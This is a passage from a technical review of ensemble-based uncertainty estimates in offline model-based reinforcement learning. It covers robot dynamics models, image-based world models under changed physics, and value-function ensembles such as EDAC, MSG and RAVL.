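Each member also predicts a standard deviation σ, which is supposed to represent aleatoric uncertainty. The usual deep-ensemble loss makes it costly to predict a σ much smaller than the typical error. The released code instead draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and minimizes the squared distance between the sample and the true outcome y. If μ is the predicted mean, the sample is μ + σε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is therefore

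(μ − y)² + σ².

A smaller σ always lowers this loss, however wrong the mean μ is, so the loss is lowest when σ is zero. If μ is off by 0.5, a σ that matches the error gives an expected loss of 0.5, while a σ of zero gives 0.25. In the released model, the average one-step error was 1,827 times larger than σ.

Li and colleagues had taken the low σ as a sign that the environment had little randomness. Singh tested this explanation on artificial data with known noise that varied 25-fold across the inputs. Under the released loss, σ was 22 times too small and almost constant. Under the usual loss, its overall level was nearly right, but it still reflected the variation in noise only weakly.

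The released code computes the penalty from disagreement alone and discards σ, so the collapse of σ did not cause the poor coverage. Combining the usual loss with separate networks gave no improvement over separate networks alone. But the collapse would affect other heuristics used with this model, because MOPO's maximum predicted variance would be almost zero everywhere and the ensemble standard deviation would reduce to disagreement. The mistake seems uncommon. Singh examined ten public codebases with the same kind of variance output and found one that offers this way of training it as an option.

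### Rescaling by horizon

Singh also tried to correct the released model's spread after training. He multiplied the spread by a factor fitted on nine episodes and checked coverage on the tenth. The table compares a constant factor, fitted at one step, with a separate factor for each forecast length.

| Steps ahead | No correction | One constant factor | Separate factor for each length |
|---|---|---|---|
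| 1 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% |
| 32 | 7.0% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% |

Separate scaling factors restored coverage within one standard deviation at every length. Over 100 steps, however, 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a calibrated Gaussian, so more than three times as many as expected fell outside. Rescaling corrected the size of typical errors but still understated the largest ones, which are the most likely to make a robot fall.

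The method was also less dependable on new data. When Singh applied it to his own ensembles on unseen episodes, average coverage over 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks met his standard for calibration. Evidently, some intervals were too wide and offset others that were too narrow. Factors fitted to one model mostly failed when applied to another.

### When ranking is enough

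Singh's measurements cover one robot with one gait on flat ground. He trained no policy, so nobody knows how much the wrong scale degrades behavior. He also could not compare the penalty with the model's error in predicted reward, because the released data omit the robot's commanded walking speed. Li and colleagues did obtain a working gait, so the estimate was evidently usable once they had tuned the weight.

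Some uses only need disagreement to rank errors well. Engineers can use that ranking to decide which rollouts to inspect or which gaits to record next. A threshold like MOReL's also works when disagreement underestimates the error, provided it does so by the same factor in the logged data and in imagined rollouts.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward requires estimates roughly proportional to the error, so that one weight can correct them all. Lu and colleagues adjusted the weight automatically during training to keep the average weighted penalty at a chosen value. With the same settings for all twelve datasets, this scored 49 on average, compared with 34 for MOPO with settings chosen separately for each dataset. But Singh measured the one-step factor of 6.6 on recorded walking, and no single weight will suit both walking and leaping if the factor differs between them.

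Disagreement must have the correct scale when a rule is stated in physical distances or probabilities, as it must for the guarantee in MOPO's proof. Suppose a robot may step near a ledge only if the predicted foothold is at least two standard deviations from the edge. The model predicts a foothold 5 centimeters from the edge, and its networks disagree by 1 centimeter, so the rule allows the step. If the disagreement is 6.6 times too small, the required margin is about 13 centimeters and the rule should have forbidden the step. Even if disagreement ranked footholds perfectly by error, this mistake would remain, because the rule is applied to each foothold separately.

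## Image-based world models: long rollouts and changed physics

Singh could compare disagreement with error directly because the ANYmal's model predicts angles and speeds. A model that works from camera images usually predicts a list of numbers with no physical units, so a disagreement of 0.3 could correspond to a millimeter or a meter. In tests from 2026, disagreement in such models was a fairly good guide to which predictions had larger errors one step ahead, but a poor one over long rollouts. On a slippery floor, disagreement fell while the errors grew.

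### Predicting in a learned space

A color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, few of which matter for control. An *encoder* network compresses the image into a shorter list called the *latent state*. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state, so a rollout can run for many steps without producing an image.

A common design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), used in the Dreamer series of agents. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains, its latent state combines a deterministic memory of earlier steps with a random part. During training, the encoder computes the random part from the memory and the current image, and the predictor learns to match the result without the image. Other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state. The agent can then practice entirely in latent rollouts.

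Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020) adapted MOPO's penalty to images in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*. An ensemble of complete image models would take a lot of memory and computation, so they trained one encoder with several predictors. For each step of a training sequence they picked one predictor at random, which kept all the predictors in the same latent space and took about as much computation as training one. Their algorithm, LOMPO, subtracts a multiple of the predictors' disagreement from the reward. MOPO's lower bound carries over if the uncertainty estimate is admissible and the latent state contains everything needed to predict the future, but in practice LOMPO, like MOPO, uses a heuristic estimate.

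*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes a less compute-intensive ensemble of small networks that each predict one step ahead. The method rewards disagreement among the networks, instead of penalizing it, to send an agent toward places it has not seen. Unlike an offline agent, this agent can then correct its estimate with the data it collects there.

The predictors in both designs share an encoder, so they have the same weakness as the heads on the ANYmal model's shared trunk.

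### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether ensemble disagreement still reflects error after many imagined steps. They trained RSSMs with five random seeds on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forward. Each model had an ensemble of five one-step predictors. They also trained a decoder to translate latent states into body positions. To measure a rollout's error, they replayed its actions in the simulator and compared the imagined body positions with the simulator's.

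For each task and seed, 50-step rollouts started from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. Errors built up in both cases. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high but quickly fell to the same low level.

Berger and colleagues attribute the fall to an *attractor*, a region of latent space toward which rollouts drift. A predictor trained on ordinary sequences tends to output ordinary latent states, even from an unusual input. If the walking robot leaps and lands on its side, and the log contains no such landing, the model may return to predicting normal walking after a few imagined steps. All five predictors then agree, because they had plenty of data on normal walking, but the real robot is still on the ground. *MEND* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such errors, points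 out that a predicted state can be reachable and still not be where the chosen action leads. A check for unfamiliar states would miss that error.

The attractor can also inflate predicted returns. Berger and colleagues compared imagined and real rewards in rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per trained model and found that the imagined rewards were systematically too high. When the model received a new image before each one-step prediction, its reward predictions were accurate. A trained policy spends most of its time in states that earn high rewards, so these states are the most familiar to the model. A rollout that drifts toward familiar states therefore drifts toward high rewards.

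In that case a penalty subtracted at each step may be far too small. Suppose the robot falls at step 5 of a 50-step rollout, and the model then predicts 45 steps of normal walking with a reward of 1 each. If disagreement is 2 at the fall and halves at each later step, it totals about 4. The penalty weight would have to exceed 11 to cancel the rewards predicted after the fall. MOReL's threshold would work better here, provided the disagreement at the fall exceeds it.

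The evidence for the attractor itself is qualitative. Berger and colleagues took the best run for each task, projected its latent states onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the typical movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent toward the main flow. In a comparison model that predicts a cheetah's physical state, such rollouts became unstable and uncertainty stayed high. Berger and colleagues call these "observations rather than definitive findings". They suspect the cause is how RSSMs learn to compress images, but have not tested this.

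The curves of error, disagreement and reward are stronger evidence because they average hundreds or thousands of rollouts, though Berger and colleagues report no correlation between disagreement and error. Some of the fall in disagreement is also expected from the design, because they chose the unfamiliar states for their extreme disagreement, and a value chosen for being extreme is usually followed by a more ordinary one. This would not explain why the error kept building up, or why the rewards were too high from randomly chosen states.

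### Errors in features and errors in the world

Some newer models use a *frozen* encoder, which other researchers have already trained on a large collection of images. The designers leave it unchanged and train only the predictor. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five such predictors on the simulated cheetah. All five used the same frozen encoder, DINOv2, but had different random starting points. Vakalis measured error in the encoder's output, called its *features*.

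Disagreement ranked the errors well in situations typical of a policy trained for the task (Spearman correlation 0.678, 95% interval 0.635 to 0.719), but in situations produced by random behavior the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (0.027, −0.029 to 0.080). When Vakalis varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, the ranking got worse as either moved away from the policy's usual behavior, which is where a cautious agent most needs it.

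The result does not hold for every model. In two other families of world models on the same task, disagreement had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 with the error at the end of the rollout. Vakalis also combined disagreement with distance from the training data. The formula slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors but made it slightly worse in both other families. Distance alone did much worse than disagreement, with correlations of 0.521 and 0.140.

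Even an estimate that tracks feature error perfectly could miss physical mistakes. In three models from one of these families, Vakalis compared the predicted and real effects of small changes in the cheetah's actions. Across all the features, the predicted change pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). But the part that determined the cheetah's speed was almost at right angles to the real one and about twice as large, so assuming that the actions had no effect would have predicted speed better.

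*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found a similar gap in a task where a robot pushes a block. Average feature error and average physical error had a correlation of 0.85 across fifteen versions of a model, but the correlation across individual predictions was 0.012. Feature error can therefore help a designer choose between models, but it gives almost no indication of whether a particular prediction puts the block in the right place.

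### A pushing task measured in pixels

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, compared ensemble disagreement with physical error on Push-T, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface viewed from above. They used the model from *DINO-WM* (2024), which has a frozen DINOv2 encoder and plans by searching for actions whose predicted result matches an image of the goal. The model predicts a single next latent state without a variance, so an ensemble is one of the few ways to get an uncertainty estimate before acting.

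They trained three predictors and a *probe*, a small network that estimates the block's position from a latent state. The probe was off by about 2.7 pixels on held-out images, which are 512 pixels wide. Each limb of the T-shaped block is 30 pixels thick. Physical error is the distance between the block's true position in the simulator and the position the probe estimates from a predicted latent state.

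The model can run in two modes. In *open loop*, it receives one image and a list of planned actions, then feeds its own predictions back in for up to 50 steps. A planner uses this mode to compare possible plans. In *monitoring*, it predicts one step ahead from the last three real images.

Disagreement was a useful signal of physical error one step ahead under familiar conditions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.56. A prediction from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than one from the rest 80% of the time. In open loop, the correlation among predictions made equally far ahead fell to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50. The correlation was higher with all steps pooled, but the number of elapsed steps ranked the errors just as well. In Singh's audit, disagreement had ranked errors better than the step count did.

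Unfamiliar actions raised disagreement too little to reflect the increase in error. At step 10 of an open-loop rollout, the physical error was 2.6 times as large for unfamiliar actions as for familiar ones (99 pixels versus 38), but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unfamiliar actions than for the familiar ones.

### When the physics changes

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 rollouts and compared each rollout with an identical one without the change. They did this only in monitoring mode. In open loop, the model receives the same inputs with or without the change, so its predictions and ensemble disagreement are also the same. No other estimate computed from those inputs could detect the change either, so this limitation is not specific to ensembles.

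| Change | Physical error, compared with no change | Disagreement, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove | 11.2 times | 1.00 at first, 0.74 two steps later |
| Sluggish pusher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Different lighting, same physics | No real change | 1.13 times |

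The harmless lighting change raised disagreement more than any change in the physics did. Khan and Šiljak also set a disagreement alarm that sounded in 5% of unchanged rollouts, but in only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor and 3% after the shove. A safety filter triggered by high disagreement, like the one in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), could therefore intervene less often on the slippery floor than on the normal one. However, the gap between predicted and observed features doubled on the slippery floor, which supports monitors of observed error such as that in *When World Models Lie* (2026).

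Khan and Šiljak considered whether the block's movement could explain these results. Disagreement was generally higher when the block moved further, with a correlation of 0.57. On the slippery floor, the block moved about twice as far as usual, so disagreement should have risen. Among steps with similar movement, disagreement was 14% to 45% lower on the slippery floor, at every level of movement.

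They don't establish why it fell. One likely reason is that a block moving on the normal floor is being pushed, and contact is hard to predict, whereas on the slippery floor the block often slides freely. A block away from the pusher normally stays where it is, so a predictor that doesn't account for the block's motion would treat this as an easy case. This would also explain the fall after the shove.

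In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a large image model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three uncertainty estimates that need only one model, such as the spread of its predictions under different random noise. These estimates also rose in scenes with more movement. Once divided by the typical amount of movement, each had a correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality on 9,000 held-out sequences. Hansen and Wang conclude that such models fail mainly where data are scarce.

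Their result does not contradict Khan and Šiljak's. The held-out sequences came from the training tasks and had the same physics, so the amount of relevant data was a major difference between easy and hard cases. On the slippery floor, the images could look familiar even though actions no longer had their usual effects.

A new place built from familiar parts can cause a similar problem. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models in a maze, then opened a door to a previously sealed room with the same kind of walls. A good detector would give images of the new room higher uncertainty than images of the old maze. An ensemble of complete Dreamer models did so only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Ensembles of latent predictors scored 33% in two types of world model, but 59% and 83% in two others. Wen and colleagues were promoting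 a rival method, which scored between 77% and 96%, but their results still suggest that the type of world model matters a great deal.

### Why the predictors had nothing to disagree about

Khan and Šiljak first checked whether the encoder had lost the evidence of the slippery floor. They trained a classifier to tell from the features of three consecutive images whether the floor had changed. Given one example from each floor, it would pick out the slippery one 77% of the time, so the features contained evidence that the predictors did not use. The figure was lower for higher friction (60%) and for the sluggish pusher (62%), so the encoder was part of the problem in those cases.

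Khan and Šiljak next removed the motion from the predictors' input by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the block appeared to stand still. On the slippery floor, the block had typically moved 46 pixels across the three images, and this motion was the best clue to where it would go next. Yet removing it changed the one-step feature error by less than 3%. The original DINO-WM predictor, trained for much longer, did slightly better without it. When they replaced the earlier images with ones from a different rollout, errors rose by 6% to 65%. The predictions therefore depended on the content of the earlier images, but hardly at all on the block's motion between them.

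The predictors could fit the training data with little use of that motion. On the normal floor, the block stops when the pusher stops pushing, so the current image and the action almost determine the next image. Friction was also the same in every training example. The model receives the pusher's speed as a separate input, so it does not need to infer that speed from the images.

This is why adding more predictors would not help, even if their starting weights were very different. Let x be the positions in the current image, v the block's velocity and a the action. If the predictors ignore v, predictor i outputs some function fᵢ(x, a), and disagreement is the spread of f₁(x, a), f₂(x, a), f₃(x, a) and so on. Suppose two blocks are at the same position, away from the pusher, but one is at rest and the other is sliding at 20 pixels per step. Every predictor predicts that both will stay put,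 so the errors are 0 and 20 pixels, but disagreement is the same in both cases because it does not depend on v. This resembles Young's example, where an ensemble agreed because its data contained no information about a hidden bit, but here the information was available and the predictors had not learned to use it.

The argument holds only if the extra variety leaves the predictors insensitive to motion. If each predictor also contained a fixed random function of all three images, training would cancel these functions on familiar sequences but perhaps not on a block sliding by itself, so the predictors might disagree about it. Khan and Šiljak doubt that more diversity would be enough, but they list random functions of this kind and different encoders among the tests still to run.

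They prefer predictors that infer the physics from how objects have recently responded. Training on many levels of friction would probably fix this example, but the next change might involve something else that was constant in training, such as the block's weight. *LeMémoire* (2026) gives a world model a memory of recent experience from which to infer the physics, and tests it on Push-T with changed friction, mass and control delays.

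### Limits of the pushing experiment

The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, and their feature errors were more than twice as large. Longer training could change how much they disagree, and so how often they trigger an alarm. Longer training is less likely to change the main result, because the ratios compare the same predictors with and without each change, and the fully trained original was just as insensitive to motion. Every pair of predictors also gave similar results. But the original is a single network, so nobody has measured disagreement among fully trained copies.

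The probe is also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels in these experiments, compared with 7.9 pixels for the predicted block position. Its errors probably did not create the effect, because when Khan and Šiljak corrected for them, the increase on the slippery floor rose from 2.79 times to 3.04 times.

The researchers tested one world model on one task in a simulator without randomness. They caution that models with learned encoders, including LOMPO's, may behave differently, and they do not claim that MOPO or MOReL fails.

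### How general the attractor is

Khan and Šiljak did not find the pattern Berger and colleagues describe. Over 50 steps under familiar conditions, disagreement among their predictors rose steadily instead of staying low. Vakalis's results fall between the two. Imagined rollouts moved toward the training data and away from what really happened, but they did not fully meet the criteria for an attractor that Vakalis had set in advance.

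The type of model may explain the difference, since Berger and colleagues studied RSSMs with learned encoders, while the other two studies used frozen features. How the actions were chosen may matter too. In Berger and colleagues' rollouts, a trained policy chose each action in response to the imagined state, and a good policy steers back toward familiar states. Khan and Šiljak used a scripted pusher. When Wen and colleagues fed random actions into their models, rollouts ended up about twice as far from experienced states as any of those states were from their neighbors. No study has yet varied the model and the policy separately.

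A penalty would fail differently in the two cases. With an attractor, it would shrink as the imagined robot returned to familiar states and collected rewards that the real robot would not get. In Khan and Šiljak's model, the penalty would keep growing, but by similar amounts for good and bad predictions, so it would discourage long plans but do little to help the agent choose between plans of the same length.

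## Ensembles of value functions, and which error a penalty corrects

An agent can also subtract the penalty from its value function, where uncertainty has a different source. A dynamics model learns from the log, which records the state that followed each action. The log doesn't record long-run values, so a value network learns from targets of the form r + γQ(s′, a′), which include its own estimate for the policy's next action. If a′ is not in the log, any error in that estimate becomes part of the target.

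The error then spreads backward. If Q is 50 too high for a leap and γ = 0.99, the value one step before the leap is 49.5 too high, and the value a hundred steps before is about 18 too high. This assumes the policy is heading for the leap, which the inflated value makes more likely.

### Familiar steps that lead into a gap

An action can be familiar and still have a very uncertain value. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum built a small example in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022). An agent moves on a line between −1 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends at 0.75 or beyond. They recorded random movements and deleted every step that began or ended between −0.33 and 0.33. The policy they evaluated always moves 0.1 to the right.

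The policy's value should be nearly certain to the right of the gap. To the left, the log has plenty of data and single steps are easy to predict, but the value should be uncertain everywhere because the policy must later cross the gap. At −0.8, an ensemble of dynamics models should therefore disagree very little, while an ensemble of value functions should disagree a lot.

An ensemble of 64 separately trained value networks produced this pattern. The pattern disappeared in very wide networks of the kind for which the linear analysis is exact, where the spread became very small. It persisted up to the largest width tested, 32,768 units, when the weights were scaled in a different way that lets wide networks keep learning features from the data.

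### Taking the lowest of many values

Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for agents that can experiment, trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. An and colleagues applied it to fixed logs and changed only the number of networks. On data from a mediocre policy for the one-legged hopper, the algorithm scored 0.8 with two networks and 100.3 with five hundred, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Across 18 datasets for simulated running and hopping robots, it averaged 16.2 with two networks and 84.5 when the number was chosen for each task. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unlogged actions without estimating uncertainty, averaged 73.7.

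Hopper tasks needed 200 to 500 networks, while five or fewer were enough for datasets that preserve a policy's whole learning history. This is partly a difference in penalty weight. By the formula for the expected minimum, taking the minimum of five networks lowers the value estimate by about 1.2 standard deviations, and taking the minimum of 500 lowers it by about 3.0. The hopper tasks may have needed a heavier penalty rather than a more precise estimate of the spread.

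An and colleagues also checked which actions the penalty affected most. In an ensemble of ten networks trained on cheetah data, value estimates varied more for random actions than for logged actions throughout training, although random actions were an easy case, as in the dropout tests.

### Gradients that point the same way

Hundreds of networks may be necessary because a few can extrapolate in unison. Training pushes all the networks toward the same value at a logged action a. At a nearby action a + kw, where w is a direction of length 1 and k a small distance, network j predicts approximately

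Q(s, a) + k(w · gⱼ),

where gⱼ is its gradient, the direction and rate at which its value rises as the action changes. The networks share Q(s, a), so the variance of their predictions is k² times the variance of w · gⱼ. If the gradients are nearly identical, the networks agree about actions that none of them has seen.

An and colleagues scale each network's gradient to length 1 and let 1 − ε be the smallest cosine between any two gradients. Their analysis implies that, for N networks, moving a distance k in any direction produces a variance of at most k²ε(N − 1)/N. With ten networks and ε = 0.01, moving one unit along the average gradient raises the predicted value by about 1, but the standard deviation across the networks is at most 0.095. Using the minimum of the ten predictions subtracts about 0.15, so the estimate still rises by about 0.85, whether or not the gain is real.

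In the hopper experiments, performance dropped sharply when the gradients aligned. A likely cause of the alignment is that the networks share the same log, the same architecture and, in this algorithm, a single target for each recorded step.

Their remedy, EDAC, pushes the gradients apart by adding the cosines between all pairs of gradients at logged actions to the training loss, multiplied by a weight η. EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks and averaged 85.2 on the 18 datasets. It helped most on a log of only 5,000 steps in which people used a robot hand to turn a pen, scoring 52.1 compared with 9.5 for the plain minimum.

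Greater diversity does not necessarily make the estimate more accurate. The added term creates disagreement around every logged action, by an amount that depends on η, but adds no information about which actions are bad. It can also leave some directions with no disagreement. An and colleagues would have preferred to raise the variance in the direction where it is smallest, but this takes a lot of computation, so they raise the total over all directions. Two networks with opposite gradients have the largest possible total, even though the variance is zero in every direction perpendicular to those gradients.

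### When shared pessimism becomes optimism

EDAC and many other algorithms train every network on the same pessimistic target. With a lower confidence bound, this target is

y = r + γ(mean of the Qᵢ(s′, a′) − their standard deviation).

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that training every network on a shared target, with the ensemble's standard deviation subtracted, can raise values instead of lowering them. The alternative is to give network i its own target, yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), and subtract the standard deviation only when updating the policy.

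They compared the two methods in the limit of very wide networks. Let dᵢ be the part of network i's predictions left over from its random starting weights, and let C be a matrix describing how a change in the target at each logged action shifts the predictions at the actions the policy would take next. After many updates, the amounts subtracted are

independent targets: standard deviation of (1 + γC + γ²C² + …)dᵢ

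shared targets: (1 + γC + γ²C² + …) × (standard deviation of dᵢ).

Independent targets never produce a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative. The version with shared targets multiplies a standard deviation by a matrix that can have negative entries, so it can produce a bonus.

For example, suppose lowering the target at a logged action B by 1 raises the prediction at an unlogged action A by 0.8, as happens with a straight line fitted through the origin when A and B lie on opposite sides of the origin. Suppose also that γ is 0.5 and that the leftover spread is 1 at A and 4 at the action that follows B.

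With shared targets, pessimism lowers B's target by 2, which raises the prediction at A by 1.6. The agent then subtracts A's own spread of 1, which leaves A's value 0.6 *higher* than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, the spread of 4 adds disagreement at A with a standard deviation of 1.6. If this is independent of A's own spread, the total is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9, which the agent subtracts.

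Ghasemipour and colleagues then looked for this failure in random problems. They generated 1,000 small datasets, each with five episodes of five steps. States and actions were lists of 30 random numbers, and rewards were also random. They used linear value functions with γ = 0.5 and discarded the datasets on which the calculation might diverge. In 221 of the runs, the shared penalty was negative for at least one action the policy would take next. The failure is easy to produce, but random data cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs with real robots.

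Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and usually subtracts four or eight standard deviations. They tested it on mazes in which a simulated four-legged "ant" must get from one corner to the opposite one. In the logged data, the ant runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is at the goal. The agent therefore has to join pieces of different paths, and the value at the start depends on a long chain of other estimates. The table compares MSG with implicit Q-learning, the best earlier method.

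| Maze and dataset | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets, which differed from MSG in two lines of code, failed completely on these mazes with either 4 or 64 networks. Three kinds of ensemble that need less compute, including one whose members share a trunk, failed in most settings. The shared-trunk result is consistent with Singh's finding that a shared trunk makes the ANYmal model's disagreement too small.

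Shared targets can still work. An and colleagues used them in all their experiments and did well on running and hopping tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues got worse results on such tasks. When they raised the number of networks from 4 to 64, the scores of the shared minimum fell sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. They describe these datasets as close to imitation problems, in which long chains of estimates presumably matter less.

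The maze scores don't isolate the ensemble's effect either, because in three of the four mazes the best version of MSG with 64 networks also included a term like CQL's, which lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of logged ones. Independent targets guarantee an estimate below the ensemble's average, but that average may itself be too high. If every network overrates a leap by 20 and the standard deviation across networks is 1, subtracting eight standard deviations still leaves the estimate 12 too high.

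### A worst case that no network predicts

Taking the minimum separately for each action can also be too pessimistic. Suppose one network estimates the value of turning left as 10 and turning right as 0, and another network's estimates are reversed. Under either network, a policy that picks a direction at random has a value of 5. Taking the minimum for each turn first gives 0 for both, so the policy's estimated value is 0 instead of 5.

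Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the separate minimums with a set of plausible value lists, each covering all the actions in a state. The agent evaluates its policy using the list in the set that gives the policy the lowest value. If the set is a box containing every combination of the networks' values, the method reduces to An and colleagues' plain minimum. A smaller set contains only weighted averages of the networks' complete lists, and it gives the random policy in the earlier example its value of 5. They mainly use an ellipsoid fitted to the lists, which reflects how the values of different actions vary together.

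The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce. In a simulated moon lander with 1,000 recorded steps, the ellipsoid scored 97 and the box scored 69. With 100,000 steps, they scored 104 and 98. On a simple pole-balancing task, the ellipsoid scored 79 and the box scored 76 with 1,000 steps, and both scored 100 with 100,000.

This pattern is encouraging because epistemic uncertainty should matter most when data are scarce. The gain may come from representing that uncertainty better, but the agent may also have benefited from being less pessimistic. In tests on two small problems, an ellipsoid covering 90% of the networks' lists consistently beat one covering all of them.

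Chenreddy and Delage also point out a weakness in their training objective. All the value lists learn from the same target, so the loss can be lowest when the lists are all identical and the set shrinks to a point. To prevent this, they use early stopping, built-in random variation or similar measures. As in Young's example, training to completion could remove the disagreement that the agent depends on.

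### A perfect model that makes agents fail

Agents with a dynamics model also have value functions, and errors in those values can be mistaken for errors in the model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. A perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize, so every model-uncertainty penalty becomes zero, and all algorithms that share this procedure, including MOPO, become identical. If model error were the only problem, the algorithms should have done at least as well as they did with the learned model.

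The table shows scores for MOBILE, then one of the best penalized algorithms, and for RAVL, the replacement that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mediocre policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Cheetah, recorded while learning | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Cheetah, mediocre and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
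| Hopper, mediocre policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, recorded while learning | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, recorded while learning | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Five of the nine scores fell by more than 80%, though the cheetah scores mostly held up. Sims and colleagues attribute the drops to short rollouts. Designers start each rollout from a logged state and stop it after k steps to keep the model's errors from building up. (MOPO's bound assumes full-length rollouts.) Some states can then be reached only at step k, whatever the policy does. For example, a walking robot might need at least ten steps to reach a certain speed, in rollouts that end at step ten.

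An *edge-of-reach* state appears in the training data only as a next state s′. The target for the preceding step uses its value, but no update trains that value because no rollout continues from the state. If the value is too high, the policy steers toward the state, and the error spreads backward through the other estimates. Unlogged actions cause the same problem for model-free agents.

In a toy version, an agent moves on a plane with known dynamics, in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at just the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

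In experiments on the standard robot tasks with a learned model, value estimates for the walker exploded when there was no penalty. Exaggerated rewards could explain this only if the model had predicted rewards of around 100 million, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

RAVL drops the penalty on model uncertainty and takes the minimum over an ensemble of value functions, with EDAC's diversity term. In the toy problem, the value functions disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so the ensemble detected those states. With learned models, RAVL scored about as well as MOBILE on most datasets. Sims and colleagues also found that penalties on model uncertainty tend to be high where value functions disagree, probably because both rise with distance from the logged states. They conclude that the earlier penalties worked mainly because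 they happened to suppress untrained values.

That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. Testing with a perfect model shows that correcting model error is not enough, but the penalties may still have helped correct it when the model was imperfect. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that an agent may need both kinds of penalty elsewhere.

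RAVL's ensemble would not detect an error in the dynamics model. Its value functions learn from imagined rollouts, so their estimates differ at states that the rollouts rarely continue from. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot lands a leap upright and keeps walking, every value function learns from that false landing, and they can all give leaping a very high value.

### Stopping rollouts instead of subtracting

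If short rollouts create untrained values, longer ones should reduce the damage. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* follows this idea with an algorithm called NEUBAY, which has no uncertainty penalty. Over a rollout of H steps, the target for the starting action is effectively

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(final state and action).

If γ is 0.99, a final value that is 100 too high raises the target by 95 when it comes after 5 steps, by 37 after 100 steps and by less than 1 after 500. The predicted rewards may also be wrong, but they are usually less biased than the final value.

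The argument for dropping the penalty begins with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, called arms. The log contains only arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. An ensemble of reward models trained on this log disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0, so the disagreement correctly identified the unseen arm. But with a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses arm 0, even if arm 1 is much better.

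NEUBAY's agent instead trains on many models from the ensemble and has a memory, so it can try arm 1 and then settle on the better arm. Suppose it has 100 pulls and uses the first ten on arm 1. If arm 1 gives a reward 10% of the time, the trial loses about 4 out of an expected 50 rewards. If arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time, staying with it gains about 40. This reasoning works when a bad pull loses one unit of reward, but not when a bad action could break a robot.

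The bandit is about the easiest possible test of ensemble disagreement. It has only two actions, one of which is absent from the data, so the ensemble doesn't have to rank many unfamiliar actions by error.

In larger tasks, NEUBAY uses disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout. It trains 100 dynamics models, picks one for each rollout, and stops when disagreement exceeds the highest value in the log. Like MOReL's threshold, this rule is unaffected if disagreement is too small by the same factor everywhere, but NEUBAY does not penalize the agent for reaching the threshold, as MOReL does. Uncertainty still affects the agent's choices, because an action that leads to a fall in half the models has a low average value.

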